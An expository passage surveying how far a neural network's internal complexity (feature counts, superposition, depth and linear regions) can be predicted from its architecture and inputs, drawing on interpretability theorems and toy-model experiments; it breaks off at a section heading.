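# Predicting the internal complexity of neural networks from their architecture and inputs

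## What the internal complexity of a network means

A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical steps. Training adjusts its constants, called weights, until the program does well on a large set of examples. Before training, engineers choose the architecture, which sets how many steps run one after another, how many numbers each step produces, and what kind of arithmetic it does. They also know, at least roughly, what data the network will see. They don't know what the trained network will compute between input and output, and finding out is slow work, done one network at a time. This raises the question of how far someone could infer a network's internal complexity (how much it represents inside, and how elaborately) from its architecture and inputs alone.

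Such an inference would be useful to people who audit AI systems. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) points out that outside tests can show that a system has a dangerous capability, but not that it lacks one. Looking inside might help with that, though it takes a lot of computing and researchers' time. An auditor who knew beforehand roughly how much there was to find could plan the search, and could tell whether an inspection that found ten thousand internal features had covered most of the network or only a small part.

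### Layers, activations and the residual stream

Each step is a layer, which takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds constants, and usually passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of layers could compute nothing more than a single layer could, because a linear map of a linear map is also linear.

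For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers called activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. A layer's width is its number of neurons, and a network's depth is its number of layers. A layer maps each input to a point in its activation space, which is a plane for a layer of width 2 and has 768 dimensions for a layer of width 768.

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, arrange their layers around a residual stream. This is a running vector, one for each word or word fragment of the text, that starts out as an encoding of the input. Every layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result. If $h_0$ is the starting vector and $u_k$ is whatever layer $k$ adds, then after $\ell$ layers the stream holds

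$$h_\ell = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_\ell .$$

So layer twenty can build on what layer three added, but it doesn't have to. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares this to a wide radio band, where two components can pass information to each other when the directions one writes in line up with the directions the other reads from.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a text being in French or a picture containing a dog. Researchers now usually treat a feature as a direction in activation space, rather than assuming the simplest arrangement, in which every feature has its own neuron. The feature's strength is how far the activations extend along its direction. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote the activations as the sum $f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots$, where $f_1,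 f_2, \dots$ are the features' values and $w_1, w_2, \dots$ are their directions. Word vectors are a familiar example, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen".

In this picture, deciding whether a text is in French can take a complicated computation, because only the last stage, from feature values to activations, has to be linear. Even this linearity is approximate, and Barez and colleagues list several exceptions, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces.

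A researcher can check whether activations encode some property by fitting a linear probe. They collect activations for many labelled inputs, fit a linear map that predicts the label from the activations, and test it on new inputs. A good score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it, since the computation in later layers may not depend on it.

Superposition makes a poor score hard to interpret. A space of $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a network stores more than $m$ features along overlapping directions, and a decoder can still read each one back. An active feature interferes with the reading of any other whose direction overlaps with its own. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines a set of features as being in superposition if every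 feature overlaps with at least one other and a single decoder can recover all of them to a stated accuracy.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the smallest example, which uses one neuron. Feature A adds $+1$ to the neuron's value and feature B adds $-1$. Each is present independently with probability $p$. A decoder that takes a positive value to mean A and a negative value to mean B is wrong only when both are present and cancel. For each feature, it recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of the variance, which is about 95% when $p$ is 0.05. The best linear decoder recovers exactly half for any $p$. A linear probe can therefore get a mediocre score on a feature that a single ReLU recovers almost perfectly.

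Whether a network benefits from superposition, in which features share dimensions, depends largely on how rarely the features are active. Researchers suspect superposition in large models because, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes, these models have thousands of dimensions per layer but apparently millions of distinct concepts. Superposition has been observed in toy networks, but Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models.

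### Four quantities under one name

A network's "complexity" can mean at least four quantities: the number of features, the number of dimensions its activations occupy, the number of steps it composes in sequence, and the length of its shortest description. Even in very simple cases, one of these can be large while another is small.

Take twelve features, one for each month, and place their directions 30 degrees apart around a circle in a plane. When a text mentions December and no other month, the activation vector is an arrow of length 1 pointing at December. Its projection on the December direction is 1, on November and January it is about 0.87, and on the rest it is smaller. A threshold at 0.9 therefore picks out the right month every time, and the layer holds twelve features in two dimensions. (The scheme fails if January and July turn up together. They point in opposite directions and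 add up to zero, which is also the code for no month at all.)

Something close to this happens in practice. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network on records of which words, out of 10,000, occur in a stretch of text. The network was trained to compress each record into 1,000 numbers and then reconstruct it. When they projected the directions for the names of the twelve months onto the two axes along which those directions varied most, the projections formed a circle.

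The number of occupied dimensions can also differ from the width. According to *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a trained transformer of width 768 uses roughly the same part of its space at every depth and leaves about 580 dimensions free, so it works in a little under 200. Activations hardly ever vary along a free direction, which may be empty or may carry a very rare feature. The 200 or so working dimensions could hold fewer than 200 features or, as with the months, far more.

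The number of sequential steps can be large while everything else stays small. For example, a layer with two ReLU neurons can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half by computing $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12)$, which equals $2x$ up to the midpoint and $2 - 2x$ beyond it. If fifty of these layers are stacked, each folds the result of the one before, and the output is a zigzag of $2^{50}$ straight pieces. A single hidden layer would need about one neuron for every bend to match it. Yet the stack passes only one number from layer to layer, and it can be described completely as folding the interval in half fifty times.

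A network that has memorised a random yes or no for each of 10,000 names is the opposite case. Its computation has very few sequential steps, since one layer can recognise the name and the next can give the answer. But for almost any list of random answers, a full description of the network needs about 10,000 bits, because the list can't be compressed.

Depth only sets an upper limit on how many sequential steps a network can perform. If every layer of a 48-layer transformer used only $h_0$ from the sum above, the computation would be just one layer long. Effective depth is the usual term for the number of layers whose results later layers build on. Description length has a different problem, because no general procedure can compute the shortest description of an arbitrary program, so any measurement has to use a proxy.

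### Why mixed neurons are no measure

Counting a network's polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, is a rough shortcut for measuring its internal complexity. Many neurons in real networks are polysemantic, and a network full of them looks complicated.

Shi and colleagues give a two-feature example that shows what goes wrong. Let features A and B have values $a$ and $b$, and store them in two neurons. At first each feature has a neuron to itself, so the neurons read $n_1 = a$ and $n_2 = b$. Now turn both directions by 45 degrees. A points along $(0.71, 0.71)$ and B along $(-0.71, 0.71)$, and the neurons read

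$$n_1 = 0.71\,(a - b), \qquad n_2 = 0.71\,(a + b).$$

Features A and B now each move both neurons, so each neuron looks mixed when examined on its own. But the inner product of the two directions is $-0.5 + 0.5 = 0$, so they are still at right angles and neither feature interferes with the other. Adding the two neurons and multiplying by 0.71 gives back $a$, and subtracting the first from the second and multiplying by 0.71 gives back $b$. Nothing is in superposition, because there are still only two features in two dimensions after the turn.

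The rotation can also leave the network's behaviour unchanged. Elhage and colleagues noted that one can apply an invertible linear map to a set of word vectors, build the inverse into the next weights, and get an identical model. This works wherever the architecture doesn't single out individual neurons, such as in the residual stream. It doesn't work where a function like ReLU acts on each neuron separately, because a rotation just before the ReLU changes which values are set to zero, so in those layers it at least makes sense to ask what a single neuron responds to.

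If a network has more features than neurons, some neurons must represent more than one feature, by the pigeonhole argument in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026). But polysemantic neurons don't imply that features outnumber neurons. Barez and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues, who showed that such neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

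### Three views of what decides complexity

On the size view, a network's internal complexity can mostly be predicted from its architecture. Width limits how many features a layer can hold and process, and depth limits how many steps the network can compose, so a bigger network is more complex inside.

On the inputs view, a network learns to represent the distinctions in its data that help with its task, and any further capacity goes unused. Elhage and colleagues found early support for this when they gave a small network five features to store in two dimensions. The same architecture stored only the two most important features when the features were common, and stored more when they were rare.

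On the training view, many different settings of the weights suit the same architecture and data, and the details of training determine which one the network ends up with. For instance, Prieto and colleagues found that related words clustered only weakly in a compressing network 800 dimensions wide, and that the clusters came back when they added weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

Each view could be right about a different quantity. For example, width might limit the number of features, while the data determine how many dimensions those features occupy.

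### What a successful prediction requires

Inferring a network's internal complexity from its architecture and inputs requires a prediction made before looking inside the network, because it is easy to find something intricate in a trained network and explain afterwards why its size or data produced it. The prediction must be specific enough to be wrong. Testing it requires measuring the same quantity that was predicted, since a count of occupied dimensions cannot confirm a prediction about the number of features. The test also needs a baseline, which shows what the same measurement would have returned if the prediction had been uninformative.

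Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) met all of these requirements on a small scale in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They generated training sequences from a random process with three hidden states. An ideal predictor's beliefs about the hidden state can be plotted as points in a triangle, and they worked out the pattern of these points from the process alone. They then trained a transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream and used linear regression to find the pattern in a two-dimensional subspace of its activations.

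A regression with 64 inputs has some freedom to create a pattern itself, so they checked whether it had. The pattern still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. It collapsed to a point when they shuffled which beliefs went with which inputs. It was only partly there in checkpoints from earlier in training.

Checks like these matter because methods for looking inside networks easily find seemingly meaningful patterns in networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, and the standard statistics of the time identified brain regions that seemed to respond. The paper describes a similar result with BERT, an older language model. A probe on the model's layers could tell positive from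 negative film reviews with some success, even though the model's weights were random.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into candidate features. The researchers used language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters and scored how well a written description of each candidate predicted when it was active. In many settings, the models with random weights scored about as well as the trained ones. The number of different words or word fragments a candidate responded to did distinguish them, rising from layer to layer in the trained models but not in the random ones.

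A network with random weights is a good baseline for the dispute between the three views. It has the full architecture and receives the real inputs but has not been trained, so any complexity it shows must come from the architecture and inputs.

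## The case that size and depth decide complexity

Theorems support the view that size and depth decide complexity. A theorem about an architecture holds for every network with that architecture, whatever data it later receives, so an auditor can apply it without looking inside the network. According to the theorems about width, storing features requires far less width than computing new features from stored ones.

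### Storing features and reading them back

Besides its $n$ directions at exact right angles, a layer of width $n$ has room for many more that are nearly at right angles, which follows from a 1984 lemma by Johnson and Lindenstrauss. To see why, pick $M$ directions at random. The chance that two given directions overlap by more than $\varepsilon$ (that their inner product is larger than $\varepsilon$ in absolute value) is at most $2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$. There are fewer than $M^2/2$ pairs, so the expected number of overlapping pairs is below $M^2 e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$. If that is at most one, some choice of directions has no overlapping pair at all. So a layer can hold at least

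$$M = e^{n\varepsilon^2/4}$$

directions. For a width of 4,096, this is about 28,000 directions if overlaps of 0.1 are acceptable, and about $6 \times 10^{17}$ if overlaps of 0.2 are. Doubling the width squares the number. If this were the only limit, width would tell an auditor almost nothing, because no plausible list of concepts would fill the layer.

A small overlap guarantees that one active feature disturbs the reading of another only slightly, but these disturbances can add up when many features are active. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) asked how wide a layer must be for one linear map to read all $m$ features to within $\varepsilon$, on every input with at most $k$ active features. If every overlap is below $\varepsilon/k$, then $k$ active features together disturb a reading by less than $\varepsilon$. Putting $\varepsilon/k$ into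 the formula above gives a sufficient width of $4k^2 \ln m / \varepsilon^2$. This width grows with the square of the number of features active at once, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features.

They also proved that no other arrangement can do much better, because the width must be at least on the order of $k^2 \log(m/k) / \log k$. This is harder to show because a network can read a feature along a different direction from the one that stores it. Suppose it stores "cat" along $(1, 0)$ and "happy" along $(0.6, 0.8)$, which overlap a lot. A probe along $(1, -0.75)$ responds with 1 to "cat" and 0 to "happy", and a probe along $(0, 1.25)$ does the opposite. Both readings are exact, so proving that some stored directions must overlap would not prove the bound.

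Garg and colleagues instead looked at the table of how strongly each feature's probe responds to each stored feature. The diagonal entries must be close to 1. But the features all pass through $n$ neurons, so the table's rank is at most $n$, and a 2003 result by Alon implies that such a table has a large off-diagonal entry if $n$ is too small. The same is true of any large enough subset of the features, so the table has many large off-diagonal entries. A counting theorem about graphs then shows that some probe responds noticeably to at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of those responses have the same sign, and an input that activates these $k$ features makes that probe's reading wrong by more than $\varepsilon$.

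A nonlinear decoder can work with much less width. In compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, the decoder finds the list of feature values with the smallest total absolute value among those that would produce the observed activations. Candès, Tao, Donoho and others showed in the 2000s that this sparse optimisation recovers $k$ active features exactly at a width of about $k \log(m/k)$, provided the directions are suitable, as random ones usually are. With a million features, and ignoring constants, going from 5 to 20 active features raises the required width from about 350 to 5,500 for a linear map, but only from about 60 to 220 for sparse optimisation.

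The next layer of a network can't run a search like that in one step, since it only forms weighted sums and applies a simple function to each. Garg and colleagues found that adding a constant and an activation function to the linear probe hardly lowers the required width for on/off features. This is consistent with the one-neuron example, where a ReLU reads two opposed features almost perfectly, because the ReLU's score is an average that rare inputs with both features barely affect, whereas the theorem requires a good reading for every combination of up to $k$ features. Training usually optimizes average performance, so a trained network might pack its features more tightly than the $k^2$ rule allows.

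So even for storage, an auditor who knows the width also needs to know $k$, which depends on the inputs, and what counts as reading a feature back.

### Computing new features

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) found a much tighter limit for computation. Their main example is a network that receives on/off inputs and must compute $m'$ new features, each the AND of two particular inputs (on only if both are on). The architecture is fixed, and the weights determine which AND each output computes.

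The proof counts how many different functions the weights must be able to specify. The ANDs of $m'$ pairs of inputs can appear at the outputs in $m'!$ different orders. Each order is a different function, because the order determines which output turns on when both inputs of a pair are on. Different functions need different weights, so the weights must carry at least $\log_2(m'!)$ bits, or roughly $m' \log m'$. Ten ANDs have 3,628,800 possible orders and need 22 bits, and a million ANDs need about 18.5 million bits.

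If each parameter carries a fixed number of bits, the network needs on the order of $m' \log m'$ parameters. A weight matrix between two layers of width $n$ has $n^2$ entries, so with a fixed number of layers, $n$ must be at least on the order of $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$. Turned around, this gives a ceiling on the number of features that $n$ neurons can compute:

$$m' = O\!\left(\frac{n^2}{\log n}\right).$$

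For $n = 4{,}096$, $n^2$ is about 16.8 million and the base-2 logarithm of $n$ is 12, which gives about 1.4 million features if constants are ignored. The constants matter, because if one weight matrix used all 16 bits of every entry, the same count would allow about 12 million features, and each additional matrix would raise that number further. Even 12 million is far below the $6 \times 10^{17}$ directions that the same layer could store.

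The argument is very general. It doesn't depend on the activation function or the wiring, and it would apply to any program whose behaviour is set by a string of parameters. It also survives errors. Adler and Shavit let the network fail on a fixed share of the test inputs, as long as that is less than half, and counted only orderings so different from one another that a partly wrong network still matches just one of them. This is how error-correcting codes work. (The test inputs each have to switch on one of the chosen pairs. On pairs in general, a network that always answered "off" could be right most of the time.)

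They then built a network that comes close to the limit. In the simplest case, where each input appears in only one AND, every output gets its own random set of neurons. Both inputs of the AND connect to every neuron in that set with weight 1, and each neuron subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it is active when both inputs are on. The sets overlap, so some neurons respond to the wrong ANDs, but averaging over each set and applying a threshold removes this noise. Inputs that appear in many ANDs are handled differently. The full construction takes about $\sqrt{m'} \log m'$ neurons for $m'$ ANDs and a constant number of layers. For a million ANDs, the lower bound is about 4,500 neurons and the construction uses about 20,000, ignoring constant factors in both.

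Adler and Shavit concluded that the parameter count is a good estimate of how many features a network computes. They reasoned that computing $m'$ features requires at least about $m' \log m'$ parameters, and their construction uses about $m' \log^2 m'$, so the largest possible number of features is proportional to the parameter count, up to logarithmic factors. This is probably the best version of the size view. To use this estimate, an auditor would only have to look up the parameter count, which developers of open models publish.

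However, the theorem bounds capacity, so the parameter count estimates the actual number of features only if training fills that capacity. Part of the bound also comes from labelling the outputs. If their order doesn't matter and the network may make some errors, the proven requirement falls to a number of bits proportional to $m'$. This changes the ceiling only slightly, to about $n^2$. The construction also assumes that at most two inputs are on. With $v$ inputs on, its width grows by a factor of about $v2^v \log m$, where $m$ is the number of inputs. For $v = 10$, $v2^v$ alone is more than 10,000.

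### A single function can be much cheaper

A more serious problem for the estimate is that the bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any list of ANDs from a large family, while a single function can need far fewer neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied the function that computes the ANDs of all pairs of $m$ inputs. The obvious network uses one neuron per pair to compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, so it needs 499,500 neurons for a thousand inputs.

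In their construction, each neuron is instead connected to a random subset of the inputs and becomes active when at least two of them are on. To compute the AND of two inputs, a linear map averages all the neurons connected to both. Other inputs also activate some of these neurons, but if few inputs are on, this happens rarely enough that the average stays close to the correct value. The required width grows only as a power of $\log m$, or as $\sqrt{m}$ up to logarithmic factors if the inputs are themselves in superposition. The number of ANDs grows as $m^2$, so the network computes far more features than $n^2/\log n$. This doesn't contradict the counting argument, because "all pairs" is one fixed list, and specifying it takes very few bits.

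These results describe what happens as $m$ becomes very large. The exponent in the first case is 8, and Shi and colleagues calculate that $\log_2^8 m$ is about $2.5 \times 10^{10}$ for a million inputs. Using one neuron per pair would take $5 \times 10^{11}$, so the construction reduces the count by a factor of twenty at most. For a thousand inputs, the formula gives about 97 million neurons, far more than one per pair.

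Hänni and colleagues also proved that a linear map can read all pairwise ANDs from a wide enough layer with random weights. Each pair needs its own set of readout weights, built from the signs of the random weights. So if "features computed" means features that a well-chosen linear map could read, an untrained network computes an enormous number of them, although no later layer uses any. On this definition, size does decide complexity, but we learn little from the count about what the network does.

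### Depth and the number of linear pieces

The classic result on depth uses the two-neuron folding layer from earlier, whose output we call $f(x)$. Each added fold doubles the number of straight pieces in the network's output, which we can show by induction. One fold has two pieces. Suppose that $L$ folds in a row produce a zigzag with $2^L$ pieces, and that we add one more fold in front. As $x$ goes from 0 to ½, $f(x)$ goes from 0 to 1, so the later layers produce their whole zigzag in half the width. As $x$ goes from ½ to 1, $f(x)$ goes back from 1 to 0, and they produce it again in reverse. The new zigzag therefore has $2 \cdot 2^L = 2^{L+1}$ pieces.

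A shallow network needs far more neurons to produce as many straight pieces as a deep one can. With a single number as input, each neuron in the first hidden layer adds at most one bend, so $w$ neurons produce at most $w + 1$ pieces. Each neuron in the next layer can add at most one bend within each of those pieces, so the layer splits each piece into at most $w + 1$ parts. After $L$ layers of width $w$, there are at most $(w+1)^L$ pieces. The zigzag from fifty folds has $2^{50}$ pieces and uses 100 neurons in all. A network with five hidden layers needs at least 1,023 neurons in each layer to produce that many.

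A function with far fewer pieces can't approximate the zigzag well either. The zigzag crosses the height ½ once on every piece, and a function with far fewer pieces crosses it too few times, so it is on the wrong side of ½ for much of the interval. Telgarsky turned this into a general theorem in *Benefits of Depth in Neural Networks* (2016). For every $k$, there are networks with about $k^3$ layers and a constant number of neurons per layer that no network with about $k$ layers can approximate unless it has on the order of $2^k$ neurons.

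Networks with several inputs divide the input space into linear regions, within which the network computes a single linear function. Montúfar, Pascanu, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, showed that networks with $n_0$ inputs and $L$ hidden layers of width $n \ge n_0$ can have at least

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n}{n_0} \right\rfloor^{n_0 (L-1)} \sum_{j=0}^{n_0} \binom{n}{j}$$

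regions. The idea is again folding. Each layer maps several parts of the space onto the same place, and whatever the later layers draw there shows up in all of those parts, like a cut made through folded paper. With two inputs and 80 neurons in one hidden layer, the maximum is 3,241 regions. If the same 80 neurons form eight layers of ten, the formula gives about 342 billion.

A network with 342 billion regions sounds extremely complex, but this one has only 811 parameters, so the regions can't be independent of one another. Most are copies. The zigzag is similar: whether its output after fifty folds is above or below ½ depends only on whether the 50th and 51st binary digits of $x$ differ. That takes many steps to find out by folding, but it is a very simple fact about $x$. (It also requires an input with at least 51 digits. If the input has only 16, there are 65,536 possible values of $x$,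 and no network can show more pieces than that.)

### How near networks come to these ceilings

The depth results above all show what a network can do with some setting of its weights. Hanin and Rolnick studied typical settings in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019). They proved that with ordinary random initial weights, the average number of regions along a line through the input space grows in proportion to the total number of neurons, not exponentially with depth. The zigzag needs every layer to stretch its input by a factor of two and fold it in exactly the right place, while the usual random weights keep signals at roughly the same scale from layer to layer.

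A second paper from the same year, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, bounds the average number of patterns of active and inactive neurons by roughly the number of neurons raised to the power of the input dimension. For 80 neurons and two inputs, this gives 6,400, up to a constant factor, whether the neurons form one layer or eight. So the gap between three thousand regions and 342 billion mostly disappears in typical networks. The count also stayed near this bound during training, even in networks trained to memorise random labels, where having many regions should help.

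This is strong evidence against using region counts to predict complexity from depth, but weaker evidence against depth itself, because a network can compose many useful steps without creating exponentially many regions. For example, Hänni and colleagues sketch a proof that a network of width $n$ can imitate a logical circuit of width about $n^{1.5}$, using two network layers for each circuit layer. Every second layer corrects the errors that superposition causes, which could otherwise grow exponentially with depth. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a width of 4,096 corresponds to about 262,000 features per step, and depth limits the number of steps. How many steps a trained language model actually composes has to be measured.

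### What training finds

The weights in the constructions for computing in superposition were chosen by hand, which raises a similar question about whether training would find the same solution. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, tested this by training small networks on the all-pairs AND task. The standard network had 100 inputs, with exactly three on at a time, and 1,000 ReLU neurons from which a linear layer had to read all 4,950 ANDs. It succeeded with far fewer neurons than ANDs, but its circuit was quite different from the one in the theory. Most weights are zero in the construction by Hänni and colleagues, whereas every neuron in the trained network read every input, with a weight of around 0.1 or −0.25 in no discernible pattern.

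For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four groups, depending on which of two possible weights they give each input. If both inputs are on, neurons with two positive weights respond strongly and the other groups are silent. If only one is on, neurons with a positive weight for it respond, whatever their weight for the other. Adding the average responses of the two groups with matching weights and subtracting those of the two groups with mixed weights leaves a signal only when both inputs are on. Every neuron therefore contributes to every AND. Newgas found that ANDs were spread across neurons in the same way when there were enough neurons to give each AND its own neuron.

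When about ten or more of the 100 inputs were on, training tended to produce cruder solutions, particularly in networks with no more neurons than inputs. Some just added the two inputs together, and others left the first layer's weights at their initial values.

Researchers also disagree about whether networks learn to compute more nonlinear functions than they have neurons, which is called compressed computation. According to Shi and colleagues, Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. The network did better than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which Braun and colleagues took as evidence of compressed computation. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the network's fixed random embedding had added a linear mixture of the features to the task. When they removed the mixture, the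 advantage disappeared. Bhagat and colleagues' curves come from single training runs, and they could not fully explain how the network had used the mixture.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained on the task without the mixture. When they penalised the square of each error, as is usual, the network again computed only half of the features. When they penalised the fourth power, which gives large errors much more weight, it spread its errors over all 100 features. Each feature now used five to seven neurons, and each neuron contributed to ten to twelve features. Transplanting one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons switched the output to the second feature in every pair they tested, so the network was using the shared code to compute its outputs. Those outputs were still about 19% too small on average. With the same number of neurons and the same kind of inputs,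 the choice of penalty decided whether the network computed 50 features or approximated 100, so no formula based on size alone could have predicted both results.

The clearest match between theory and training comes from *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025). The researchers trained small networks to evaluate logical formulas such as "$x_3$ and $x_{11}$, or $x_9$ and $x_{13}$, or …", and looked at the signs of the weights. One network had 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and a formula with eight such pairs. Among the neurons that pushed the answer towards "true", the two inputs of each pair had almost identical weights. The pair $x_3$ and $x_{11}$ shared positive weights on six neurons, and $x_9$ and $x_{13}$ on four, two of which were among those six. The researchers call this feature channel coding. Each AND has a set of neurons as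 its code, and codes can overlap to a limited extent, much as in the construction by Adler and Shavit. Other neurons pushed the answer towards "false" when only one input of a pair was on.

Eight pairs would have fitted into 16 neurons without sharing. Adler and colleagues suggest that training produced overlapping codes anyway because there are many more of them than non-overlapping ones, but they haven't proved this.

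They then used the codes to predict when a network would run out of room. These networks had 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons, and had to learn formulas with between 2 and 64 clauses, each an AND of four inputs. About half the neurons pushed towards "true", and about half of their weights were positive. With $j$ neurons, $\ell$ inputs and $c$ clauses, that leaves roughly $j\ell/4$ positive weights for coding. A clause uses four of them on each neuron in its code, so the average code can have at most about

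$$\frac{j\ell}{16c}$$

neurons. With 32 neurons, 32 inputs and 32 clauses this is two, and the trained networks reached almost exactly that. It was also about where they began to fail. At all three sizes, errors appeared when the number of clauses reached the number of hidden neurons, and the networks found no other method once the codes no longer fitted.

Size helps predict the length of these networks' codes, but only when the network is nearly full. The formula also needs the number of clauses, which comes from the task. With 64 neurons and four clauses, there was room for codes of 32 neurons, but the trained networks used about 14. The networks broke down at about one clause per neuron, so, as Adler and colleagues acknowledge, they never really computed in superposition. The $n^2/\log n$ ceiling would be around 200 features for 32 neurons, although it applies to a different task with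 two-input ANDs and many outputs.

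## The case that inputs decide complexity, from sparsity and correlation

The storage limits in the last section depend on how many features the inputs activate at once, and they give only the maximum a layer could hold. On the inputs view, the statistics of the data determine what a network stores within those limits. The network keeps or drops a feature depending on how often it occurs, and arranges features according to which ones occur together. Most of the evidence comes from small networks trained on artificial data, where researchers choose the features and so know which ones to look for.

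### A network that only stores features

The standard example is the toy model by Elhage and colleagues, which compresses $d$ features into $m$ dimensions and then rebuilds them. (From here on, $d$ counts features and $m$ counts dimensions.) Each feature $x_i$ is zero with probability $1-p$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

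Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. To rebuild the feature, the network takes the inner product of $h$ with that same direction, adds a constant $b_i$ (the bias) and applies a ReLU. Training minimises the average of

$$\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how heavily errors on feature $i$ count. In a network that has to tell dog breeds apart, floppy ears would have a high importance.

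Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features of different importance in two dimensions. When all five were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was active with probability $p = 0.2$, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At $p = 0.1$ it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The ReLU is essential to this. In a version with 20 features and 5 dimensions, a network without the final ReLU stored the five most important features no matter how rare they were. Without a ReLU, any overlap between two directions adds error whenever either feature is active, and storing more than $m$ features never lowers the loss.

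The ReLU can remove interference between features when only one is active. With five features at $p = 0.1$, 92% of inputs have at most one active feature. If feature $i$ is active with value 1, the reading of another feature $j$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)$. When the overlap $W_j \cdot W_i$ is negative and the bias is zero, the reading is zero, so the overlap causes no error. In a pentagon, each feature has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. The network can cancel the positive overlaps with a negative bias, and lengthen the directions slightly to make up for what the bias subtracts from active features.

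Two features stored in opposite directions interfere only when both are active. If each is active independently with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^2$, while the benefit of storing an extra feature is roughly proportional to $p$. As $p$ shrinks, the benefit eventually outweighs the interference.

### When sharing a dimension pays

We can calculate where this happens for two features and one dimension. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second importance $r \le 1$.

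One option is to store the first feature exactly and drop the second. The best guess for the dropped feature is its mean, $p/2$, which the network can supply through the bias. The remaining error is the feature's variance. Its mean square is $p/3$ and the square of its mean is $p^2/4$, so dropping it costs

$$r\left(\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}\right).$$

The other option is to store the features as $+1$ and $-1$ with zero biases, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. If only one feature is active, both readings are exact. If both are active, the network reads the larger one as the difference and the smaller one as zero, so both readings are off by the smaller value. The mean square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is $1/6$, which makes the cost

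$$\frac{(1+r)\,p^2}{6}.$$

Setting the second cost below the first and solving for $p$ shows that storing both wins when

$$p < \frac{4r}{2 + 5r}.$$

The threshold is 0.57 for two equally important features, 0.16 if the second is a tenth as important as the first, and about 0.02 if it is a hundredth as important. So an unimportant feature is represented only if both it and the other feature are rare.

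This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Below the threshold, dropping the second feature can't be the best solution, because storing both at $\pm 1$ is better. Above it, sharing might still be better than dropping the feature, since other weights and biases may do better than weights of $\pm 1$ and biases of zero.

In a comment published with the toy model, Tom McGrath solved the two-feature case exactly for networks without biases. The best weights were often somewhat different from $\pm 1$. He also found a solution that Elhage and colleagues had missed, where both features are common and important and both have a weight near $1/\sqrt{2}$. Each output is then the average of the two features, so the network stores their sum and neither feature separately. When the features are equally important, averaging gives a loss of $p/3 - p^2/4$, the same as dropping one feature and outputting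 its mean. A network without biases can't output a constant mean, so dropping a feature gives a loss of $p/3$ and averaging is better.

The threshold also depends on the values features take when active. If they are simply on or off and equally important, the same comparison gives $p(1-p)$ for dropping one and $2p^2$ for storing both, so the threshold is 1/3 instead of 0.57. Shi and colleagues get 1/2 for on/off features because their network outputs 0 for the dropped feature instead of its mean. They also describe a 2022 result by Scherlis and colleagues for a different toy model, which has a quadratic objective. In that model, the outcome depends on the mean fourth power of a feature divided by the square of its mean square. Moderately important features share dimensions if this ratio is above 3, its value for a bell curve, while below 3 each feature gets a whole dimension or nothing. For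 a feature that is $+1$ or $-1$ with total probability $p$ and zero otherwise, the ratio is $1/p$, so sharing starts below $p = 1/3$.

Elhage and colleagues compared this kind of calculation with training. For each of many combinations of $p$ and the second feature's importance, they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the others. The resulting phase diagram has three regions, in which the network uses its one dimension to store only the first feature, both features in opposite directions, or only the second. These regions closely resembled the ones they calculated from the losses of the three solutions. The boundaries are mostly sharp because the best solution changes where two loss curves cross. The trained and calculated diagrams also matched for three features in two dimensions.

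This predicts what a network stores from its inputs, and training confirmed the prediction. However, researchers at Redwood Research replicated the diagrams and found that they looked quite different with other activation functions, so the architecture still matters even when its size stays the same.

### Polytopes and fractions of a dimension

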